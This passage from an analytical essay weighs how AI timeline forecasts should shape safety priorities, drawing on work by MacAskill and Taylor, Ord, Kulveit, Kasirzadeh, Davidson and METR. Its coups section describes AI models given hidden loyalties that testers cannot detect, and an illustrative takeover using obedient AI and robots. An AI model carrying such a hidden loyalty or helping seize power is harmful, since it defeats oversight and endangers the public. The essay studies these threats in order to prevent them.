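| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
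| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or a pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Thinking those values through, and trading well with people who have others | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| All four | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Taylor's published total for 2045 is 0.14, but her four figures multiply to about 0.157. That makes the 2035 future about 75 per cent more valuable than the 2045 one, rather than the published 93 per cent. The order of the three dates stays the same.

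Taylor's reasoning about the first row shows why the middle date does best. For 2027, she gives the US an 85 per cent chance of a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, and a 22 per cent chance that a tiny group then takes control. She gives China a 10 per cent chance of such a lead, and a 50 per cent chance that a tiny group then takes control. Together these give a risk of about 24 per cent, which leaves the 76 per cent in the table. For 2045, she lowers the risk within a dominant US to 7 per cent, because takeoff would be slower and people would be better prepared. But she also raises China's chance of dominating to 50 per cent, which cancels out the improvement.

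MacAskill and Taylor had expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, but changed their minds when they saw how much China's growing influence affected the result. They also say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 highest. Several rows are guesses they couldn't explain in detail, so the decimal places mean little.

Taylor expects the future to be roughly four times as good as MacAskill does, mostly because MacAskill is much less hopeful about the values of whoever ends up with power. This gap hardly affects the comparison between dates, which depends only on ratios, but it matters a lot more for the choice between kinds of work. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80 per cent, cutting the risk by one percentage point raises that chance to 81 per cent, a relative increase of 1.25 per cent. Trajectory work matches this if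 it raises the value of the future by the same proportion. For 2035, that is an increase of about 0.0034 on Taylor's figures but only 0.0009 on MacAskill's. Someone pessimistic about human values therefore has a reason to work on the trajectory whatever the timeline.

### Why researchers and funders get different answers

By both authors' figures, a future without a takeover is worth 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

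MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers may well meet this condition. They can start at once, and in 2027 few other people would be ready to help. By 2035, governments and philanthropists will have had longer to notice the problem, so the world is more likely to deal with it without these researchers and policymakers.

Money is different because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. New organisations need time to grow, and new researchers need training. A funder who has until 2035 can build up gradually. A slower takeoff might also allow the funder to hire human-level AI workers while people can still control them. Once an AI can do a job, a funder can pay for a thousand copies of it without a long hiring process. So the authors suggest that funders who want to prevent a takeover should plan for a date closer to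 2035.

Waiting also gives the field time to grow. The effective altruism community has supplied much of the money and many of the people for AI safety, and MacAskill and Taylor estimate that it has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, it would have two to six times the resources at the end of 2035 that it had at the end of 2027. But it might instead shrink or lose interest before then.

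For trajectory work, they tentatively recommend focusing on dates such as 2045. They expect takeover risk to be lower if AI arrives later, so an improvement is more likely to survive. They don't know whether making the improvement would be easier or harder. People will understand the problems better by 2045, but safety researchers will probably have less influence, since governments or Chinese companies may be running the leading projects by then.

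All of this leaves out how likely each date is. A difference of 30 to 50 per cent in the value of the future is small compared with the disagreements among forecasters. If someone thinks 2027 is three times as likely as 2035, that ratio easily outweighs the difference in value. The leverage figures should sway people who are fairly undecided about the date more than those with a confident forecast.

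The division between "takeover" and "trajectory" work doesn't match the division between capability risk and institutional risk. MacAskill and Taylor class preventing AI-enabled coups as trajectory work, though such a coup depends on very capable AI as well as on weak institutions. Their general advice also fits coup prevention badly. On Taylor's numbers, the chance that the US gains a dominant lead and a tiny group then takes control is about 19 per cent in the 2027 scenario and 2.5 per cent in the 2045 one. The risk that coup prevention in the US addresses is therefore much larger if AI arrives early, whatever is true of trajectory work on average.

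The note also measures only effects on the long-term future. By that standard, Robodebt barely counts unless it made later governments worse. A person who cares about wrongly billed claimants for their own sake would rate the auditors' leverage higher in every column of the table.

### Planning for many dates at once

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that well-informed people disagree so much that everybody should spread their probabilities over a wide range of years rather than pick a date. His median is 2038 for AI that has doubled the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His 80 per cent range runs from three years to a hundred.

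Even people known for short timelines had wide ranges. When Ord published the essay in March, Daniel Kokotajlo of the *AI 2027* team thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave only a 27 per cent chance that it would happen by then, and a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term and got 28 per cent for the current term, 35 for the next, 13 for the one after and 24 for everything later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65 per cent of the forecast. Kokotajlo's group has since moved its dates much earlier.

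Ord warns politicians against treating "nobody knows" as permission to choose a convenient date. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, he compares AI to a volcano that may erupt within a year or not for ten years. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. These will be useless in an early eruption but could save the town in a later one.

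So Ord wants a portfolio of work that prepares for both early and late AI. He thinks most governments should do more to prepare for early AI. People who already work on AI risk may instead put too little effort into projects that take five years or more, such as starting a research field or rising through a government department. Plans based on today's companies and politicians could be useless by 2035. By then, different companies may lead, China's chip industry may no longer need the West, and double-digit unemployment may have made strict regulation popular.

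His example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI about a 20 per cent chance of arriving first, so the book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. The book is still the better choice if, without AI arriving first, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the writer's best quick project. For any chance p that AI arrives first, the slow project has to be at least 1/(1 − p) times as good, which is twice as good at 50 per cent and five times as good at 80 per cent.

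In the interview, Ord says some slow projects might be 10 or 100 times better than the quick alternative, which would justify them even at 80 per cent. A few probably are that much better, but people starting long projects are usually too optimistic about them, and Ord says quick work has an extra advantage because it is more neglected now. In *Broad Timelines*, he guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

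### Does work for one future help in another?

In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that forecasts should be broad but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. He gave a 25 per cent chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50 per cent chance within five. He also thought that work aimed at short timelines would be fairly useful if AI took longer, while work aimed at long timelines would be less useful if AI came soon.

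In the invented example at the start, this would mean raising the leverage of work on superhuman AI in the long future, say from 1 to 2. The second forecaster, who gives that future a probability of 0.6, would then value this work at 2.1 instead of 1.5. Work on institutions would still rank first at 2.5, but its lead would shrink from 1 to 0.4.

Greenblatt is probably right about skills. A researcher who learns to detect deception in today's models can apply that skill to later ones, while a student who is halfway through a long degree when advanced AI arrives has not yet contributed. MacAskill and Taylor agree that urgent work builds a community that can move on to other problems, but they add that some slow work loses value if delayed, such as supporting candidates for junior political offices and developing AI safety research in China. If a new audit agency needs ten years to become competent,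 starting it five years from now means it won't be competent for fifteen years.

Another commenter doubted that short-timeline work does so little damage in longer futures. AI companies can justify speeding up the race by arguing that powerful AI is coming soon and that careful people should build it first. If they do, some urgent work could have negative leverage in a long future.

Greenblatt's claim compares short-term work with long-term work, and both categories include technical and institutional work. Some technical research is slow, while an institutional rule about who may approve the use of a new model could take effect next month. Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, whereas policy in China or in middle-sized countries matters more on longer ones.

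*Which questions can't we punt?* sorts problems by whether they can wait. It suggests postponing more of the questions about later stages, including how to align superintelligence and how to prevent coups that use strong AI. On this view, even someone who firmly prioritises capability risk might leave part of the central problem for later.

### An example with a master's degree

*Timelines to what?*, a post on the blog of the funder Coefficient Giving, uses more realistic figures. It asks when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI, since some will come before any given milestone and others after it. Greenblatt had endorsed a rough answer in conversation. The post then triples the weight of the years before 2029, cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third, and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

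| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Suppose someone could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make them 40 per cent more effective until the end of 2036. On the unweighted figures, they would give up about 15 points of importance and gain 40 per cent of 45, or 18 points, so the degree is worth it. On the figures weighted for leverage, they would give up 44 points to gain about 17, so the degree is not worth it, even though the forecast is the same.

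According to the post, the weights could be completely wrong, because they crudely reuse answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 staff survey. In this case the exact number hardly matters, since any weight above 1.2 for the years before 2029 would reverse the decision. It matters more for a funder dividing a large budget, because equal weights would reduce the share of attention given to the years before 2029 from 44 per cent to 15 per cent.

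Delaney points out that whether leverage is highest in the early years may depend on how dangerous a person thinks AI is overall, so two people with the same timelines could focus on opposite ends of them. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from unusually short timelines, and should focus on those. If they instead think catastrophe very likely, they may regard the short timelines as already lost and put their effort into longer ones, where humanity still has a reasonable chance.

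Delaney thinks the arguments for short timelines are slightly stronger, and suggests planning around the date by which one thinks AI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving. But he would have people specialise, with staff at AI companies and in key government jobs focusing on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all believe the same forecast. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord also prefers specialisation, so that someone prepares for each plausible date without everyone having to prepare for all of them.

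## Views in which the forecast does not fix the priority

People who specialise by date must still decide what to work on, and those who expect the same future often fear different things about it. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to quickly surpass human experts, but they worry about the people giving it orders. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes how civilisation could collapse after years of lesser harms, without superintelligence.

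The table sorts these and other views by two forecasts. "Short timelines" means that AI able to do the research humans do arrives within about ten years of the forecast. "Fast takeoff" means that AI then reaches superintelligence within a few years.

| Forecast | Who | What they put first |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, fast takeoff | AI Futures Project | Superhuman capability |
| Short timelines, fast takeoff | Davidson and colleagues | Checks on whoever commands the AI |
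| Short timelines, slow takeoff | Sam Altman, 2023 | Building AGI early and learning to make it safe along the way |
| Long timelines, fast takeoff | Bostrom, 2014 | Keeping control of superintelligence |
| Long timelines, slow takeoff | Narayanan and Kapoor | Institutions |
| Long timelines, slow takeoff | Kasirzadeh | Sudden and gradual dangers, about equally |

Some of these placements are approximate. Davidson and colleagues give no date for superhuman AI, though the short story accompanying their report begins in 2030. Kasirzadeh sets her scenario in 2040 as an illustration. Altman, who runs OpenAI, was describing the combination he considered safest, not necessarily the most likely one. He thought that if AGI came early, companies could coordinate more easily and there would be less spare computing power to fuel a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

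Only the views of the AI Futures Project and of Narayanan and Kapoor clearly fit the expected pattern, in which the forecast determines the priority. In his book, Bostrom gave human-level machine intelligence a fair chance of arriving by mid-century, then decades away, but he still prioritized the risk from superintelligence. The speed of takeoff mattered more to him than the date. The views that fit worst combine a gradual takeoff with a permanent catastrophe, or a fast takeoff with institutional remedies.

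### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control without any sudden jump in AI ability or any AI plotting to seize power. The argument starts from the observation that markets and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work. People also steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but the systems' dependence on their work may protect them more than voting does. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

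For over a century, about 60 per cent of US GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to produce things for them.

Governments could likewise come to depend less on workers for revenue. Suppose workers pay 80 of every 100 dollars that a government collects. A policy that cuts their incomes by 10 per cent then costs the government about 8 dollars. If AI companies pay 90 of the 100 dollars and workers only 10, the same policy costs it about 1 dollar. These numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles that of "rentier states", which live off income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens.

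Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, which complicates this comparison. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still depends on its citizens' work. Its experience may be a reason to strengthen institutions before the money arrives.

Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them loyal. AI could do much of their work and help a government predict protests and shut them down early. People would then lose the option of revolt as a last resort at about the same time they lost their economic importance.

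Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not stop this even if they noticed it, because each company or country gains by handing over a little more, and those that hold back fall behind. Attempts to fix one part of the problem can also make another part worse. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would keep people fed, but they would depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer depend on them for taxes.

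The outcome might look like success for a long time. People could be richer than ever while having less and less say over what the economy produces or what the government does. In the more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford the basics.

Alignment work in the usual sense would not be enough to prevent this, because every AI system could be doing exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates that could represent ordinary people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps unless countries coordinate, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

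So the stakes are close to those in *AI 2027*, but many of the remedies would be familiar to someone who puts institutions first. The argument still needs a forecast, because it assumes that AI will eventually do nearly all work better or more cheaply than people. If humans outperform the best AI at many jobs for another 50 years, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, the process might stall early. The speed of the process matters much less, because nothing in it would reverse the handover, whether that took five years or fifty. Fifty years would, however, give people far more time to find a plan.

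### Many smaller harms

Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligence ends humanity's prospects, from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

In her scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake material has made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

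This view differs from gradual disempowerment, which needs no trigger and could happen in a booming economy. It also gives more importance to harms that people usually treat as AI ethics issues, such as surveillance and disinformation. If these harms can add up to a catastrophe, someone who cares only about human extinction or permanent collapse still has a reason to work on them.

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide. But economies recovered, so it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent, and that claim is the weakest part of the scenario.

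For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh wants central control of advanced AI development, modelled on nuclear nonproliferation. For accumulative risk, she wants many separate bodies to watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. These bodies would need to know how much accumulated damage is too much. She leaves setting those thresholds to later work, so it is hard to say how well her proposal would work.

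### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks both of these accounts describe too smooth a decline, because people form movements and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s.

Part of this critique comes from institutional economics, which studies how laws, customs and organisations affect economic choices. Early decisions can determine how a technology develops and be expensive to reverse. For example, the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them standard. AI companies and governments are now making comparable choices about open models, training data and regulation.

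Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's worker protections and social security might help it absorb job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party could control deployment more tightly. If so, a single worldwide slide into disempowerment looks less likely.

This is a good objection to how smoothly the scenarios unfold, but a weaker one to how they end. Lock-in can trap people as well as protect them. A welfare department that lets AI make all its decisions for ten years may no longer employ anyone who knows how to take the work back. Countries with different rules would also still compete with each other. If Europe kept people in charge and grew much more slowly as a result, it would come under pressure to change its rules. The strength of that pressure would depend on how much human oversight costs, which neither side has measured.

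The history of resistance is also less reassuring than it seems, since Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The professionals whose jobs AI threatens may be better at organising than textile workers were, but strikes work because employers need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that bargaining power, so resistance would have the best chance of succeeding if it came early.

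Jedlička says the two accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. That is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose model allows for temporary recoveries. Jedlička also concedes that society could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt might strengthen those already in power. His critique is therefore a reason to expect more conflict and more variety between countries, but only a weak reason to think that people will keep control.

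His own proposal is the "social singularity", a point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of superintelligence become strong enough to redirect AI development. This possibility is awkward for anyone who bases priorities on forecasts. A widely believed forecast of superintelligence in 2028 could lead to restrictions that prevent it, so the forecast would be useful even though it turned out to be wrong.

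### Who commands the AI

Dictators need soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their policies and workers to keep the economy going. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this check on power in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. The head of an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, which the model would build into its successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack the army's robots. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

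In their illustrative story, the US government puts all frontier AI development into one project in 2030. Its director gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a hidden loyalty into everything they design. Outside testers can't find it because the project is so far ahead of everyone else. The military adopts the systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House.

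In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan (2025) introduces Davidson as a researcher on takeoff speeds who has more recently studied coups. If AI takes over AI research, the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals, and the people running it would have more power and less supervision. A faster takeoff therefore makes this institutional problem worse. Making AI obey its developers would not solve it, because people plotting a coup need AI that obeys them.

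The remedies for AI-enabled coups are mostly checks inside companies and governments. Auditors could test models for secret loyalties, companies could disclose what their systems can do, and security teams could stop insiders from tampering with training. Many of these checks would also help against an AI that tried to seize power for itself. Davidson considers coups about as important as AI takeover and much more neglected, so an additional researcher might do more good working on coups even if takeover is somewhat more likely.

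A commenter on his post raised the difficulty that preventing coups could do harm. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a coup would destroy a tenth of it. If the chance of an AI takeover is otherwise 20 per cent, the expected loss is 20 per cent of the future's value. A coup that ended the race to build AI, and with it the danger of a takeover, would cut the loss to 10 per cent.

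The best reply is that a successful coup requires an AI that seizes power and then hands it to a person, which is most likely where the AI is obedient anyway. If the chance of an AI takeover in those cases is only 5 per cent, the coup doubles the expected loss from 5 to 10 per cent. Davidson also rejects the premise that a coup would be so much less bad, and has argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse than AI doing so. Still, the exchange shows that choosing between these problems requires knowing how work on one affects the other.

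Another commenter worried that leaders who took the threat seriously might install their own allies to supervise AI companies. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. They therefore recommend putting safeguards in place early, while nobody knows who would benefit from a coup, and including some that no single person can remove. This is sensible, but it relies on companies and governments limiting their own power before they have to.

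### Harm from AI that works as intended

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, make a case that needs no date for superhuman AI. They are law professors at Boston University, and by "institutions" they mean the shared norms behind fields such as law, journalism and higher education, more than particular courts or newspapers. They think the AI that organisations already use weakens these norms in three ways:

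- people hand over tasks that require skill, and their own skills decline
- automated decisions remove the moments when someone might have reflected or objected
- people deal with machines when they would otherwise have dealt with each other, so they have fewer chances to argue things out and build a shared purpose.

Better AI would not necessarily reduce the risk to institutions. In a discussion for Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) considered how AI can undermine expertise whether it is accurate or inaccurate. Experts have to correct an unreliable system's mistakes, but they have less reason to practise their own skills when the system is reliable. For example, a young lawyer who has a model draft every argument may never learn to recognise a bad one. Hendrix (2026) writes in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* that in most instances the damage comes from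 AI that works exactly as intended.

Robodebt fits the point about automated decisions well, since it removed the conversations in which an officer might have discovered that a debt was false. It is less clear that AI damages institutions by its nature. Schmitz and Bryson propose using AI in government only where people remain accountable and can check that it works. Hartzog and Silbey reply that officials and companies in a hurry, or under pressure to make money, would weaken these safeguards. That is plausible, but it puts much of the blame on incentives, which laws can change. They also say AI would harm institutions even if everyone used it as well as possible, which is much harder to believe. A welfare office that used a model to look for its own mistakes might become more accountable.

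The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper argues mainly from social theory. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, notes in its discussion that public trust in institutions has fallen year after year, and Hartzog and Silbey acknowledge that institutions were already fragile. Separating AI's contribution from other causes would take careful comparisons.

The argument still depends partly on forecasts. Hartzog and Silbey expect more damage as organisations use more AI, so the scale of the damage depends on how widely AI is adopted. The argument also depends on AI continuing to work roughly as it does now. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who admired the paper, says in *How Generative AI is destroying society* that it counts against current approaches to AI, but not every possible approach.

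Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could agree with Hartzog and Silbey and still put capability risk first, reasoning that damage to universities and newspapers is slower and less severe. But that person may also want governments to pause AI development, and a pause would require competent regulators, courts that can enforce the rules, and journalists who find out when companies break them.

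### What else the forecast needs

An early date and a fast takeoff favour the capability-centred priority only with some further premises:

1. Losing control of superhuman AI would be much harder to reverse than the harm organisations do with AI.
2. Institutions can't change quickly enough to make much difference.
3. A capable system can be dangerous before people deploy it widely.

Institutional harm can be harder to correct than Robodebt's false debts were. A ruler whose AI systems had replaced the army and the workforce would have little to fear from strikes or desertion, and gradual disempowerment could remove, one by one, the means of reversing it. Someone who thinks these outcomes are as permanent as an AI takeover needs a reason other than permanence to put capability risk first.

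The prospects for institutional work depend partly on how fast institutions can change relative to AI. Some changes are quick. A company could decide this month to require a second person's approval before any executive changes a model's instructions. A fast takeoff is therefore a reason to choose institutional work that can finish in time, not necessarily a reason to abandon institutional work. A slow takeoff doesn't guarantee success, because if AI weakens courts and legislatures faster than reformers can strengthen them, extra decades could leave society less able to respond.

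In accounts of gradual loss of control, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, the danger comes mainly from deploying AI. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), AI has to spread through the economy and displace workers before people lose their livelihoods and their autonomy. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Agent-4 becomes dangerous inside the company that built it. Coups are somewhere in between, because a model could acquire a secret loyalty inside a laboratory, but the plotters would still need an army that used the model or that the model could hack.

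## Observations that moved forecasts from 2023 to 2025

If forecasts decide priorities, people who change their forecasts should at least reconsider what they work on. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, some prominent researchers began to expect powerful AI much earlier than they had before. In 2025, mixed results led many forecasters to move their dates later.

### Hinton and Bengio

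Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, had thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. In May 2023 he left Google, said he no longer believed that, and began warning that AI might take control from humans. His reasons for changing his mind included GPT-4 and his conclusion that digital systems might learn better than brains do, because many copies of a model can study different things and share everything they learn. His priority changed along with his forecast, but his new view of how AI learns might have worried him even if his forecast had stayed the same.

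Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that it could be a few years or decades away. By then he had signed an open letter asking companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he was turning his own research towards safety. His earlier public work on AI's harms had included a declaration on responsible AI and support for a ban on autonomous weapons, both mostly about how organisations use the technology. Bengio fits the expected pattern well, since his priorities moved towards capability risk as his forecast shortened.

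Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with both men, saw the same models but didn't change his forecast. He thought language models would not lead to human-level AI, partly because they learn too little about the physical world from text. GPT-4 could change the forecasts only of people who thought it was a step towards something much more capable.

### How METR measures progress

In late 2024 OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, models that reason at length before they answer. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, short timelines then spread quickly through the AI world. But it was hard to say how much better the new models were, because each benchmark has its own scale and models quickly reach the top of it.

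In March 2025 METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, proposed the time a task takes a skilled human as a common scale. Its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), describes 170 tasks, mostly in software. In one of the shortest, a model picks out which of four files is a certain kind of program, which takes a person about three seconds. In a much longer one, it must make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, which takes a person about eight hours.

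Professionals with about five years' experience did most of the tasks against the clock. METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needed an hour and another needed four, it counted as a two-hour task. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the time themselves. Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and the team fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

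Here t is the task's length and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50 per cent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the AI succeeds half the time on tasks of length h. METR calls h the 50 per cent time horizon.

The best model in the first version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. A later version added o3, at 110 minutes, meaning that o3 would succeed on about half its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person that long. Horizons at 80 per cent reliability were four to six times shorter. If o3's was five times shorter, o3 could do 22-minute tasks four times out of five, and the curve's symmetry implies that it could do nine-hour tasks about one time in five.

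A company deciding whether to hand over a job to AI would care more about the 22-minute horizon at 80 per cent reliability than the longer one at 50 per cent, and might want far higher reliability still. But the gap between the two horizons affects when AI can handle a given length of task more than it affects the trend, because both horizons doubled at about the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the gap at about two doublings, so AI should reach 80 per cent reliability on a given length of task about 14 months after reaching 50 per cent.

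GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Reaching 110 minutes took nearly twelve doublings. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a likely range of 166 to 240. If that rate continued, AI would manage month-long software tasks (167 working hours) around mid-2029.

The estimate depends heavily on which years of data it uses. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's announcement, noted that using only models from 2024 and 2025 would make the date about two and a half years earlier. That faster trend was based on only seven leading models, but by late 2026 it looked like the better guide.

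### Do tidy tasks flatter AI?

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program usually scores the answers. Real jobs often involve other people, limited resources and unwritten goals, so an AI could get very good at METR's tasks and still do a real job poorly.

Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the AI is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that messiness mostly delays AI's ability to do a task rather than preventing it. Even the messiest tasks in the set were tidier than many ordinary jobs, so the test can't rule out slower improvement on those jobs.

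METR's time horizons also depend on whose time is measured. On a few real tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI's results were in line with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. So a horizon of 110 minutes refers to tasks that take a competent newcomer that long, and someone who knows the project might finish them in 6 to 22 minutes.

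The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, later reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so some of the apparent progress in the two years after it may have been easy to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

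The chart influenced the debate. Nguyen and Fithian write that it helped prompt calls to slow down AI, including from Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. But Bengio had asked for a pause two years before the chart existed, so the chart can't be why he first wanted one, though it may have given him a better argument for it.

### An employee who never learns

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to help make his podcast. He wrote in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that this had lengthened his timelines. The models could rewrite a transcript or pick out a clip about half as well as he wanted, and they did not improve with practice. A human editor notices what the audience likes and improves over months, but a model loses what it has learned when the session ends.

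He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and leaving written notes for the next student. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. A company could train a model specially for each small task, but his editors had never needed such training.

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts. He also gave even odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He thought that if progress stopped, AI would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

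Patel explains slow adoption differently from Narayanan and Kapoor, who think organisations would take a long time to absorb even much better AI. He thinks large companies are held back because the models can't learn on the job as employees do, not because management is stodgy. Once AI can do this, he expects every copy to pool what it learns in thousands of different jobs, which might quickly amount to superintelligence even without better algorithms. Both views predict a fairly normal 2027, but Patel's allows for a very abrupt change after that.

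He also thought the chance of AGI in any given year would fall sharply after 2030, because companies can't keep increasing training compute fourfold a year. So the world might stay fairly normal into the 2040s if AGI doesn't arrive soon.

Patel's longer timelines didn't change his priorities. He said that preparing for misaligned superintelligence in 2028 still made "a lot of sense" because his forecast covered a wide range of dates and 2028 was entirely plausible.

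One of the people behind *AI 2027* replied that their forecasts were closer than they looked. His own median for an intelligence explosion had moved back a year, to 2028. He agreed that AI might not be able to learn on the job until 2032 at the normal pace of progress, but he expected AI to be doing much of the research by then, which would bring that ability years sooner. His answer assumes that AI will rapidly speed up its own development, which sceptics question. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher, objected more directly that existing training methods could resemble the way people learn at work. He argued that AI is worse than people at judging its own efforts and needs more examples, but is improving in both respects.

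### Slower developers

In July, METR published a result that seemed to contradict its own chart. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced programmers to list real work they needed to do on large software projects. The programmers had contributed to these projects for five years on average, and most of the 246 tasks took a couple of hours. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

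Everyone expected AI to save time. The table's last column applies each figure to a task that would take an hour without AI.

| | Effect of AI on time | One-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
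| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The size of the slowdown is very uncertain, with a likely range of 2 to 39 per cent more time. But even after using AI for weeks, the programmers were wrong about whether it had helped them. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges the speed of AI research by asking researchers how much faster they feel.

Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. The slowdown was worse on work they knew well, and several said the AI missed things about the project that nobody had written down.

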